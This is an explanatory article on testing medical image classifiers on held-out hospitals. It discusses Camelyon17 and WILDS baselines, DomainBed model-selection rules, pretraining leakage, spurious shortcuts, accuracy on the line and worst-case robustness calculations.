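The hospitals' images differ most visibly in colour. Pathology laboratories stain tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, to make its structure visible. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) attributes the colour differences to slight variations in the stain and in how each hospital applies it. Scanners and patients can differ too, but Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found that staining was the main source of variation.

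In Camelyon17, moving to a new hospital is mostly a soft intervention on the mechanism that turns tissue into an image. Balancing the patches makes tumour tissue equally common at every hospital, whereas outcome rates differed widely between the intensive-care databases. Camelyon17 therefore comes closer than those databases to testing a single type of intervention, but it leaves out other changes that a real move to a new hospital would bring.

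### The original baseline

Koh and colleagues trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, from scratch on the three training hospitals. They did this ten times with different random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights and the order of the training images. They also tried three domain-generalisation methods. CORAL and GroupDRO also appeared in the four-database study. The third, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), penalises a network if the best final classifier on top of its features differs between hospitals. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the ten runs in parentheses.

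| Scored on | Pooled training | GroupDRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution validation | 93.2 (5.2) | 93.7 (5.2) | 95.4 (3.6) | 91.6 (7.7) |
| Validation hospital | 84.9 (3.1) | 85.5 (2.2) | 86.2 (1.4) | 86.2 (1.4) |
| Test hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 59.5 (7.7) | 64.2 (8.1) |

With pooled training, accuracy fell by 8 points at the validation hospital and 23 at the test hospital. However, the 93.2% baseline is generous, because the in-distribution validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches. Koh and colleagues took a patch every 32 pixels, so neighbouring patches share up to two thirds of their area, and a network may already have seen most of a validation patch during training. The 23-point drop therefore includes the difficulty of new slides as well as of a new hospital.

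A second comparison better isolates the effect of the hospital. Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested the networks on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although the extra slide supplied less than 2% of the training patches. Much of the drop evidently comes from the network's unfamiliarity with the test hospital's images, not just from those images being harder to classify. Koh and colleagues point out that one slide is very little data, so a network trained on more of the hospital's slides would probably do better still.

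The spread between runs is unusually large. If scores follow a normal distribution, ten networks that differ only in their random seed would typically range from about 60% to 80% accuracy at the test hospital. The spread is smaller at the validation hospital, partly because the team stopped each run when its accuracy there was highest. Koh and colleagues conclude that some runs do well at both hospitals, but nobody can reliably identify them from the training and validation data alone.

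Results at the validation hospital are also a poor guide for choosing a method. CORAL and IRM both did slightly better there than pooled training, but at the test hospital CORAL was almost 11 points worse. The standard error of that difference over seeds is about 3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point difference for IRM is less certain, and the 2-point difference for GroupDRO could easily be chance.

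### One test hospital for everyone

The main advantage of a fixed split is that results from different teams and years can be compared. According to the WILDS website, a later update added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets but left the labelled data and the metrics unchanged. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, the paper on that update, reports that methods that learn from the unlabelled data had only limited success.

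A fixed split also makes old results easy to check. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) used patches from a public copy because the official download server was unreachable, and rebuilt the split from the hospital recorded for each patch. The sizes matched those of the original split exactly. Almost six years after the benchmark appeared, the paper's DenseNet-121, trained from scratch with much the same recipe as the original baseline, reached 96.6% on in-distribution validation but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals, drops of about 18 and 29 points.

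Other models reportedly score much higher. Wizwand's *Tile-level classification on WILDS-CAM17*, an online list of benchmark results, has entries from April 2025 for eight pathology foundation models, which were pretrained on large collections of tissue images to learn general features. Their balanced accuracy ranges from 86.1% for QuiltNet to 98.3% for UNI. If these scores come from the official test hospital, pretraining has helped far more than any of the three special methods in the original comparison. But an aggregator's list is weaker evidence than a rerun with a documented split.

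Scores on this dataset don't always come from a held-out hospital. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* used the same patches to study how hospitals can train a model together without sharing data. It divided the patients within each of the five hospitals, so every test patient came from a hospital that also supplied training data. That split suits the study's purpose, but the scores don't measure performance on new hospitals. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) states that it follows the official split, but it reports 69,137 validation and 78,301 test patches, which don't match the official numbers.

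The main disadvantage of a fixed split is that every conclusion depends on one hospital. Rotating through all five would take five times as much training but would show how much the result depends on which hospital a team holds out. In Camelyon17, the accuracy of pooled training already differs by almost 15 points between the two hospitals outside the training set. Koh and colleagues themselves warn that a single new hospital may not be enough.

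The test hospital is also not a random draw from the hospitals where a model might be used. Koh and colleagues chose it because its patches looked the most distinctive, and they included datasets in WILDS only if standard models did much worse on the test data. These choices are sensible for a benchmark meant to be difficult, but they make the score a poor estimate of average risk, though it still gives a lower bound on worst-case risk.

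The 85,054 test patches also come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide share its staining and its tumour, so there is less data than the patch count implies. If accuracy varied between slides with a standard deviation of 10 points, its standard error would be at least 3 points, even as an estimate for other slides from the same hospital. It would be less than 0.2 points if the patches were independent.

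Reusing the same hospital for years makes this worse. Koh and colleagues ask for results averaged over ten seeds, which reduces the standard error from random seeds to about 2 points for pooled training. If 50 teams submitted methods exactly as good as pooled training, the best of their averages would be about 4.5 points above the true value by chance. More seeds would shrink this error, but they wouldn't help if teams gradually learned which tricks suit this hospital's stain. Koh and colleagues therefore urge developers to use the test hospital only for the final evaluation.

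### Three rules for choosing a model

Before the final evaluation, a team has to choose the settings of its method, such as how strongly to penalise differences between hospitals, and when to stop training. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed that compares domain-generalisation methods under three rules for making this choice:

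- **Selection on the training environments.** The team sets aside some data from each training environment and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training ones.
- **Leaving one environment out.** The team holds out each training environment in turn, chooses the settings with the highest average accuracy on the held-out ones, and retrains on all of them. This assumes that training and test environments come from one distribution of environments. Londschien and colleagues chose $\gamma$ this way.
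- **Selection on the test environment.** The team chooses the model that does best on data from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

The invented hospitals show how far these rules can disagree. In that example, the severity of an infection causes organ failure, and $a$ is how strongly staff respond to organ failure by ordering tests. Suppose there are three equally large training hospitals, two with $a=1$ and one with $a=-1$, and the test hospital has $a=3$. A team fits three linear models by pooled training and compares their mean squared errors:

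| Inputs to the model | New patients from the training hospitals | Leaving one hospital out | Test hospital ($a=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and test orders | **0.96** | 1.83 | 0.54 |
| Severity alone | 1.00 | **1.00** | 1.00 |
| Test orders alone | 1.85 | 3.33 | **0.27** |

Each rule selects a different model, shown in bold. On new patients from the training hospitals, the model with both inputs does best by a small margin, because two of the three hospitals have the same link between test orders and organ failure. When the team leaves out the hospital with $a=-1$, the model with both inputs learns weights of 0.5 and 0.5 from the other two and has an error of 3.5 at the third. The model with severity alone has an error of 1 at every hospital, so the leave-one-hospital-out rule selects it.

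Selection on the test hospital picks the model that uses only test orders, which is the worst by both of the other criteria. Its error at that hospital is 0.27, but only someone who already had the hospital's outcomes could have chosen this model. A developer without them would have installed one of the other models and got an error of 0.54 or 1. A held-out test is supposed to measure how well the developer's whole procedure does at a hospital whose data it has not used, but the 0.27 is the lowest error of any candidate at this hospital. If the test hospital had $a=-1$ instead, the same rule would have picked the model that uses only severity.

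Choosing a model by its test accuracy also favours lucky runs. If a team trained 20 networks whose accuracies varied as much as those of the Camelyon17 baseline, the best would score about 82% on average, 12 points above the mean. The team could report those 12 points as a gain from a new method even if the method had no effect. DomainBed limits this problem by allowing only 20 settings per method and scoring only the final version of each network, so researchers cannot also use the test data to decide when to stop training.

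### Pooled training against eight special methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared pooled training with eight special methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. They held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the entire study three times. The environments include photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, and photographs from different wildlife cameras. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for four of the methods. The last two rows are for Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, where the link between a handwritten digit's colour and its label differs in each environment.

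| Method | Chosen on training environments | Chosen by leaving one out | Chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Pooled training, coloured digits | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM, coloured digits | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

Under each rule, none of the eight methods beat pooled training by more than one point on average. Pooled training also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this came from a larger network, more variation added to the training images, careful tuning and, for one dataset, more training data. They don't claim that the special methods are useless, since some might improve with the same changes.

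The IRM results show why a comparison has to use the same model selection rule for both methods. IRM was one point worse than pooled training when the researchers selected both models using the training environments. If they had selected the IRM model using the test environment and the pooled model using the training environments, IRM would have appeared 2.2 points better. On the coloured digits, IRM has its advantage of almost 12 points only when the models are selected using the test environment. IRM can evidently produce a network that relies less on colour, but researchers wouldn't choose that network under the other two rules.

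Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that selecting settings on the training environments generally worked better than leaving one environment out. For pooled training the difference is 3.2 points, but it is only 0.8 points over the six datasets other than the coloured digits. Leaving one out compares settings on networks trained on one environment fewer than the final network, so the best settings for those networks may not be the best for the final one.

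Koh and colleagues found instead that, in WILDS, selecting models on a separate validation environment worked as well as or better than selecting them on the training environments, and for Camelyon17 it worked better. They suggest this may be because WILDS datasets tend to have more environments, which differ less from one another. Camelyon17 has only five, so that explanation doesn't fit it well. A more likely reason is that its in-distribution validation patches overlap with the training patches, so they test little besides memorisation of those slides.

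None of the seven DomainBed datasets is medical. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, and name medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. The later comparisons in intensive care gave a similar result for most special methods, so the finding is less likely to be limited to cartoons and sketches.

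### Leakage through pretraining

DomainBed's networks for real images started from weights already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, as was usual in the field. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue that this can leak information about the test environment. If the test images are photographs, the network has already seen many similar images with their labels.

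To test this, they compared two ways of training the same network. In fine-tuning, all the weights change to fit the training environments. In linear probing, only the last layer changes, so the network learns less from the training environments and the result depends more on what it learned from ImageNet. On a dataset of household and office objects, fine-tuning did slightly worse in unseen environments, reaching 65.5% compared with 67.9% for linear probing. When the test images were sketches, which look little like ImageNet, fine-tuning did much better, reaching 77.1% compared with 45.9%.

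Yu and colleagues then replaced the ImageNet weights with weights from self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels. Fine-tuning now did better on the household and office objects, at 57.3% against 43.4%. They take this as a sign that self-supervised weights leak less, and recommend comparing methods using either these weights or networks trained from scratch.

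The experiment alone doesn't prove leakage. Fine-tuning can damage features that were already good, and Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that linear probing then does better in a new environment. The self-supervised features may also be less useful without fine-tuning. With or without leakage, a high score in an unseen environment may come more from pretraining than from the method being tested, so it is weak evidence for that method.

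Their second recommendation is to score each trained model in several test environments, because settings that happen to suit one are less likely to suit several. They measured leakage as the gain in accuracy from choosing settings on test data instead of training data. In one experiment with photographs taken against different backgrounds, leakage fell from 1.26 points with one test environment to 0.72 with three. In another, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10. The reduction was smaller on a second dataset, where leakage started at less than a point.

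Yu and colleagues compared ten methods again, following both recommendations. The table shows the average accuracy of five of them over five datasets. The first results column is for the old protocol, and the other two are for self-supervised weights with two kinds of network.

| Method | ImageNet labels, ResNet-50 | Self-supervised, ResNet-50 | Self-supervised, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
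| Pooled training | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| RSC | 69.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| Fishr | 70.2 | 65.4 | 71.8 |

This comparison changes DomainBed's conclusion in one respect. SWAD came first under every protocol, 2 to 3 points ahead of pooled training. It averages the network's weights over many training steps, which tends to produce a solution that performs about as well when the weights change slightly. It doesn't look for relationships that hold in every environment, so a developer could use it with data from a single hospital. The evidence for methods that do use differences between environments remains mixed. CORAL was ahead of pooled training each time, though by only 0.1 points with the vision transformer, while Fishr lost its lead under the new protocol.

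Leakage may not explain all the changes in ranking. Yu and colleagues took most of the old scores from earlier publications, and in their own runs they tried fewer settings and used a different training schedule. They also report that the ranking of methods trained from scratch correlated more strongly with the ranking under self-supervised weights (0.58 or 0.60) than with the ranking under weights pretrained on ImageNet labels (0.26). With only ten methods, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

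Camelyon17 partly met the first recommendation before it was made. Koh and colleagues set up two leaderboards, one for networks trained from scratch without special treatment of colour, and one that also admits pretrained networks and methods designed for stains. The second recommendation is harder to follow with only five hospitals. If a team used both held-out hospitals for the final test, it would have to select its model on data from the training hospitals.

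### Pathology foundation models and the hospital's signature

Pretraining on ImageNet is unlikely to teach a network much about a Dutch hospital's stain. But a pathology foundation model learns from tissue slides, and its pretraining collection may include slides from the test hospital. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't solve this problem, because a network can learn without labels how a hospital's slides look, and in Camelyon17 the hospitals differ mostly in how their slides look.

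The scores of 86% to 98% on Wizwand's list therefore have two possible explanations. The models may have learned features of tumours that are the same in any stain, or they may have learned to handle many stains, perhaps including this one. Either would help at this hospital, but only the first would help at a hospital with a stain that no collection contains.

A high score also doesn't show that a model has discarded the hospital's signature, the features that reveal where a slide came from. Suppose a tumour classifier uses features that reveal both the tissue type and the hospital. In its training data, 90% of the patches from hospital A and 10% of those from hospital B show tumour. Take a patch whose tissue alone would justify a tumour probability of 80% if tumour and normal patches were equally common. By Bayes' rule, the classifier will give it 97% if it comes from A and 31% if it comes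 from B. At a new hospital whose slides resemble B's in colour, the classifier would miss many tumours. In Camelyon17, each hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so a classifier trained on that data would give the patch 80% at either hospital, and the signature wouldn't noticeably lower its score.

Researchers can look for a signature as in the ECG study, by training a second classifier to identify the hospital. They have to test it on slides it hasn't seen, because otherwise it can succeed by recognising individual slides. As with the ECGs, success wouldn't prove that the diagnosis depends on the signature.

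A more informative experiment would build the tumour classifier twice on the same foundation model, once with balanced training data and once with most of the tumour patches from one hospital. Both versions should have the same number of patches and the same test hospital. If accuracy falls sharply with the unbalanced data, the hospital signature is strong enough to affect the classifier. Repeating this for each of the eight models on Wizwand's list would show differences between them that their scores on balanced data can't.

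Pretraining also makes it less clear what "held out" means. The full Camelyon17 collection contains 1,000 slides from the same five hospitals, and only the 50 in the benchmark have tumour outlines. A foundation model could have trained on the other 950 without using any test patches or labels. The usual leakage check, which looks for test images in the training data, would find nothing wrong. But the model would still have trained on unlabelled data from the test hospital, which by the usual definitions is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation.

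The resulting score is still useful to a hospital that can supply its own unlabelled slides for pretraining, which is often easier than getting a pathologist to annotate them. It is probably too optimistic for a hospital that installs the finished model unchanged. Readers need to know which hospitals were in the pretraining data, as well as in the final training set, to tell which situation a score applies to, so developers need to publish both lists. Comparing scores at hospitals on and off the pretraining list would give a rough idea of how much pretraining on a hospital's slides helps, though the two groups may also differ in how hard their slides are to classify.

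A cleaner test needs a hospital that has contributed nothing to any stage of training. Developers could keep one out of pretraining and repeat the whole process, but that is expensive for a large model, and doing it for several hospitals in turn would multiply the cost. Collecting new slides from a hospital whose images have never been public is usually cheaper. Camelyon17's test hospital is unsuitable for a model with an undisclosed pretraining collection, because its slides are publicly available and may be in that collection.

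## Tests that do and do not disturb the shortcut

A model's shortcut can still work at a hospital the model has never seen. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives an example from a 2019 study of collapsed lungs. Many X-rays of the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that detects the tube can score well and still miss untreated patients. Testing on a held-out hospital may not reveal the problem, because doctors there use chest tubes too. Testing on X-rays taken before treatment would reveal it, even if they all came from the training hospitals.

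Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most standard benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that the held-out environment doesn't change the shortcut enough to harm a model that uses it. On such a benchmark, pooled training often gets the highest score, and the results can't show whether a special method made a model less dependent on shortcuts.

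### When a held-out environment exposes a shortcut

Let $f_{\text{all}}$ be a model that uses everything that helps in the training environments, and $f_{\text{stable}}$ one that uses only features whose link to the outcome never changes. A shortcut makes $f_{\text{all}}$ the more accurate of the two at home. The held-out environment exposes the shortcut only if the order reverses there:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{home}}(f_{\text{all}}) > \mathrm{acc}_{\text{home}}(f_{\text{stable}}) \quad\text{but}\quad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{away}}(f_{\text{all}}) < \mathrm{acc}_{\text{away}}(f_{\text{stable}}).$$

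Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to do this. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes two kinds of shift that qualify. In one, the shortcut's link to the outcome reverses. In the other, the shortcut becomes so noisy that relying on it hurts predictions more than it helps. A small weakening isn't enough, just as the shortcut's strength in the invented hospitals had to fall below about 0.38 before the causal predictor did better.

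The conditions are hard to check directly, because nobody has a list of the shortcuts in a set of X-rays. The researchers therefore look at a pattern across many models called accuracy on the line, in which models that are better at home are also better away. In symbols, there is a positive number $a$ and a small $\epsilon$ such that every model $f$ satisfies

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{home}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{away}}(f))\big| \le \epsilon.$$

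The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a gain from 98% to 99% is larger on this scale than one from 50% to 51%. The main theoretical result is that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets the conditions for exposing a shortcut. A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line may therefore be a poor test of robustness to shortcuts.

### Coloured digits

Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, shows why. A model classifies each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), and researchers colour the training digits so that colour usually matches the label. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a version in which colour and label agree for 90% of the digits in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the usual test environment, they agree for only 10%. The standard procedure also flips a quarter of the labels at random,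 so a model that classifies every digit correctly by shape matches the label 75% of the time.

Across the two training environments, a model that uses only colour is right 85% of the time. Adding shape doesn't help it, because colour is right more often when the two disagree. In the test environment, the colour model is right 10% of the time, while a model that uses only shape is still right 75% of the time. Real networks come close to these figures. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) lists test accuracies of 16.1% for pooled training, 66.9% for IRM and 68.8% for Fishr. A developer may not be able to reproduce such gains, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that IRM had a clear advantage on coloured digits only when they used test data to choose the model.

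If colour and label agree for a share $q$ of the digits in the held-out environment, the colour model's accuracy there is $q$, so the shape model is more accurate only if $q$ is below 75%. At $q=78\%$ the link is weaker than in either training environment, but the colour model is still more accurate, so a benchmark with this environment would be misspecified. When $q$ is between 50% and 75%, the shortcut has become too noisy, and when $q$ is below 50%, it has reversed.

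The same numbers explain the result about accuracy on the line. Take a group of networks that go by colour on a share $s$ of the digits and by shape on the rest. Their accuracy is $0.75 + 0.10s$ at home and $0.75 + (q-0.75)s$ away, so

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{away}} = 0.75 + \frac{q-0.75}{0.10}\,\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{home}} - 0.75\big).$$

The networks lie on a straight line that slopes up if $q$ is above 75% and down if it is below. In this group, accuracy on the line fails exactly when the environment exposes the shortcut.

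Networks also differ in other ways, and this can hide a shortcut. Suppose three networks all go by colour on 30% of the digits, but their accuracy at reading shapes is 65%, 70% and 75%. They score 71%, 74.5% and 78% at home and, with $q=10\%$, 48.5%, 52% and 55.5% away. The networks rank the same in both places, although each loses 22.5 points away because it relies on colour. The definition requires the pattern to hold for every model, but researchers only see some of them. If all the networks they train rely on a shortcut to about the same extent, the pattern is weak evidence about whether the shortcut matters.

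A single average over coloured environments can also mislead. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used three environments, two in which colour agreed with the label (90% and 80%) and one in which the relationship was reversed. Existing methods kept high accuracy in the first two and did poorly in the reversed one. Adding a fourth environment with 70% agreement left the worst result far below the median. When the added environment was also reversed, the worst result came much closer to the median. Testing on each environment in turn can therefore give reassuring results either because no environment reverses the shortcut or because the training data already contain a reversal.

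### Which benchmarks pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found accuracy on the line in most of them, so few qualify as tests of robustness to shortcuts. To find better tests, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. The change of record system in Boston was one such intervention, though it left some inputs empty instead of reversing their meaning.

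In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 944 networks on Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour images from five Dutch hospitals. They compared the networks' accuracy at the training hospitals with their accuracy at two hospitals held out of training. The correlation was 0.99 at Hospital 4 and 0.80 at Hospital 5. They count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, so by that threshold both hospitals fail as tests of shortcuts.

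This conclusion may not hold for the official split. Hospitals 4 and 5 supply 129,838 and 146,722 patches, while the official validation and test hospitals supply 34,904 and 85,054, so Hospitals 4 and 5 must be among the three that other teams train on. The pattern looks weaker at the official test hospital, where CORAL had the lowest accuracy of the four methods compared despite having the highest on the training hospitals, but four methods are too few to establish a trend.

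A more basic reason to doubt that Camelyon17 tests shortcuts is that tumour and normal patches are balanced within each hospital, so there is no link between stain and tumour for a new hospital to reverse. The 23-point drop at the official test hospital doesn't contradict this, because unfamiliar images can lower the accuracy of a network that uses no shortcut. The size of a drop is therefore a poor guide to whether a test disturbed a shortcut.

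Researchers can add a dependence that the original data lack. *CIV-DG* (2026) removed some of the Camelyon17 images so that an artificial grouping of the rest became strongly correlated with the hospital, without changing the tumour labels. SWAD, the weight-averaging method that led the earlier comparison on photographs and drawings, had an average accuracy of 92.5% on the altered data but only 67.8% in its worst group, a problem the average alone would have hidden. Because the researchers invented the grouping, the result doesn't show how often hospitals contain groups like this.

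### Searching for the patients whom the average hides

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find such groups without knowing what defines them. It works as follows:

1. Train many different networks on the same training environments, and measure each one's accuracy on new data from those environments.
2. Record which networks classify each image from the held-out environment correctly.
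3. Fix a number $S$, and search for the $S$ held-out images on which the networks' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their accuracy at home.
4. Recompute that correlation with networks that played no part in the search.

There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to lower the correlation. It adds a penalty if the weights don't add up to $S$. It uses 60% of the networks for the search, 20% to choose the settings, and 20% for the final check.

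For each benchmark, the table shows the largest subset the team reports that has a correlation of −0.3 or lower. In these subsets, networks with better accuracy at home tend to have worse accuracy away. The last column uses rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the networks.

| Held-out data | Correlation, all data | Share of data in subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
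|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a fifth source | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, Hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs from another collection | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, Hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Another wildlife camera | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

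The X-ray result is the most relevant to held-out hospitals. The team trained 1,800 networks on four X-ray collections and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single institution. Networks that did better on the training collections clearly did better across all 71,433 MIMIC-CXR test images, but they tended to do worse on a subset of 55,000. This is the only benchmark where the subset exceeds half of the test data.

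The Camelyon17 results are less convincing. At Hospital 5 the ordinary correlation is −0.62 but the rank correlation is positive, which suggests that a minority of networks with extreme scores produced the negative value. The largest subset of that hospital's data with a rank correlation below −0.3 had 15,000 patches, about a tenth of the total. The team says its conclusions hold for rank correlation, and they do on the X-rays, but not on every benchmark.

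### Could the search create the pattern?

A search through enough subsets will find strange ones, so the team included several checks. They computed the final correlation on networks that weren't used in the search, which rules out a pattern that exists only by chance in the search networks. Randomly chosen subsets of reasonable size kept the strong positive correlation of the full data. Images that looked least like the training images didn't show the reversal either. When the team searched with one family of network designs and checked with another, the negative correlation was weaker, but the conclusion held.

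These checks make it unlikely that the subsets are pure noise, but they don't show that a shortcut is responsible, because wrong labels can produce the same pattern. For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 images. Every network classifies 500 of them correctly. Another 400 are harder, with accuracy ranging from 50% for the worst network to 90% for the best. The last 100 have the wrong label, so the best network scores 10% on them and the worst 50%. Over all the images, accuracy rises from 75% for the worst network to 87% for the best. In a subset made of the 500 easy images and the 100 mislabelled ones, it falls from 92% to 85%. The ranking of the networks is perfectly reversed in 60% of the data without any shortcut, and the reversal would also appear in networks that weren't used in the search.

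The team tried to rule this out by looking at the images that networks most often got wrong, where label errors should be common. It reports correlations near zero for these images, but its detailed results are more mixed. The correlation was between −0.30 and −0.44 among the hardest 2,500 to 10,000 X-rays, and between −0.32 and −0.51 among the hardest 500 to 10,000 images at Hospital 5. Label differences are especially plausible for the X-rays, because the five collections followed different annotation guidelines. If one institution labels a faint shadow as a finding and the others don't, a network that has learned the others' standard well will do worse on that institution's images.

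The size of a subset is also hard to interpret. In the coloured digits, using colour improves accuracy in a held-out environment where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time. But if we keep all the digits with the wrong colour and drop some with the right one until agreement falls below 75%, networks that rely more on colour do worse on the remaining subset, which can contain almost 80% of the data. The same selection works on new digits from the training environments, where agreement is 85% and the subset can contain almost 60%. A large reversed subset can therefore exist without any shift between environments. Running the search on new patients from the training hospitals as well would show how much of the reversal comes from the move to a new hospital.

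The subsets still matter, because if a shortcut fails for a fifth of the patients in every hospital, those patients get worse predictions whichever hospital a team holds out. But doctors would need to know who those patients are, and OODSelect returns a list of images rather than a description of patients. For the X-rays, the researchers compared the selected images with the rest and found differences in sex, race and some diagnoses. One category of pleural disease applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full test set, which is too small a difference to tell doctors which patients are affected. A stronger test would turn a difference like this into a rule, such as "patients with pleural disease", and check whether the reversal also appears in new patients who fit the rule.

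### Two readings of the causal-predictor study

The same question arises for the study by Nastl and Hardt, in which models using all the features beat models using only causal features on the held-out domains of all 16 tasks. This could mean that restricting a model to causal features helps little in practice, or that the held-out domains didn't disturb the shortcuts, so the tests couldn't reveal the advantage of causal models.

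Both readings can be true because they answer different questions. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) points out that most theory follows the original formulation of domain generalisation, while several newer studies try to bound the error on the one unseen domain with the most extreme shift. The original formulation treats domains as draws from a distribution, so it concerns average risk. A developer who cares about average risk can largely accept the 16 results as they stand. Someone worried that a shortcut will reverse learns little from domains where the links stayed the same, as Machlanski and colleagues found they did for many of the non-causal features.

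Even for average risk, 16 wins don't rule out losses in other domains. If the tasks were independent draws, winning all of them would be compatible, at the usual 5% level, with losing in up to 17% of domains. Whether those losses matter depends on their size. Suppose colour agrees with the label for 85% of the digits in most environments and for 10% in the others. The colour model has the lower average accuracy once the reversed environments make up more than 13% of the total, which the 16 wins can't rule out. If colour still agrees with the label for 60% of the digits in the unusual environments, they would have to make up more than 40% of the total. The study is therefore good evidence against common, mild shortcut failures, but weaker evidence against rare, severe ones.

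Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues discuss a similar objection to their own work, that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate. They answer that biased associations, such as those between occupation and gender, can be so widespread that both training and test data contain them. A model that relies on such an association will do well on average in new environments but badly for the people the association doesn't fit. This is a good reason to report results separately for groups of patients, but not to prefer causal features in general, since a causal model that lacks important causes may predict worse for those patients too.

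To distinguish the two readings, an experiment could keep the 16 datasets and weaken the non-causal links step by step, as Zhang and colleagues did when they added flipped copies of the outcome to intensive-care records. Testing on more held-out domains of the same sort wouldn't distinguish them. If the causal models overtook the others after a small change, the second reading would gain support. If they did so only after the links were almost completely reversed, developers would have little reason to give up the non-causal features unless they expected such a reversal.

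### Computing the worst case from one hospital's data

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, test robustness without a dataset in which the shortcut has changed. They use data from the training distribution to calculate how a trained model would perform if a specified mechanism changed by a specified amount, then search for the worst change within the limits they set.

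Their main example concerns laboratory tests. A model predicts a disease $Y$ from a patient's age $A$, whether staff ordered a test ($O=1$) and the result $L$ if they did. The order is itself a sign of disease, as in the sepsis example. To describe a different testing policy, they shift the log-odds of ordering the test:

$$P_\delta(O=1\mid A,Y) = \sigma\big(\eta(A,Y) + \delta_1 Y + \delta_0(1-Y)\big).$$

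Here $\eta(A,Y)$ is the log-odds under the current policy, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. The number $\delta_1$ changes how often staff test patients with the disease, and $\delta_0$ how often they test patients without it. The pairs $(\delta_0,\delta_1)$ that the researchers allow define the set $\mathcal{P}$ for the worst-case risk.

The calculation doesn't need patients from another hospital because it reweights the patients already in the data. If a new policy would test half as many people with the disease, each tested patient with the disease counts half as much in the average loss, and each untested patient with the disease counts more. A hospital could check a commercial model this way, because the calculation uses only the model's loss on each patient and doesn't require access to its inner workings.

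Suppose half the patients have the disease, and staff test 80% of those who do and 20% of those who don't. A crude model that predicts disease whenever staff order a test is right 80% of the time. The table shows its accuracy when the log-odds of testing fall by $d$ for patients with the disease and rise by $d$ for those without.

| Limit on the shift, $d$ | Patients with the disease who get the test | Worst-case accuracy | Quadratic approximation |
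|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| 2 | 35% | 35% | 29% |
| 3 | 17% | 17% | −11% |

Which model has the better worst case depends heavily on the limit. Changes in testing policy would not affect a model that used only age. If that model were right 70% of the time, it would have the better worst case for any limit above about 0.54. At that limit, the worst policy tests 70% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without. Thams and colleagues note that predictors unaffected by policy changes can be too cautious when policies change only moderately. With no limit, the worst policy tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do.

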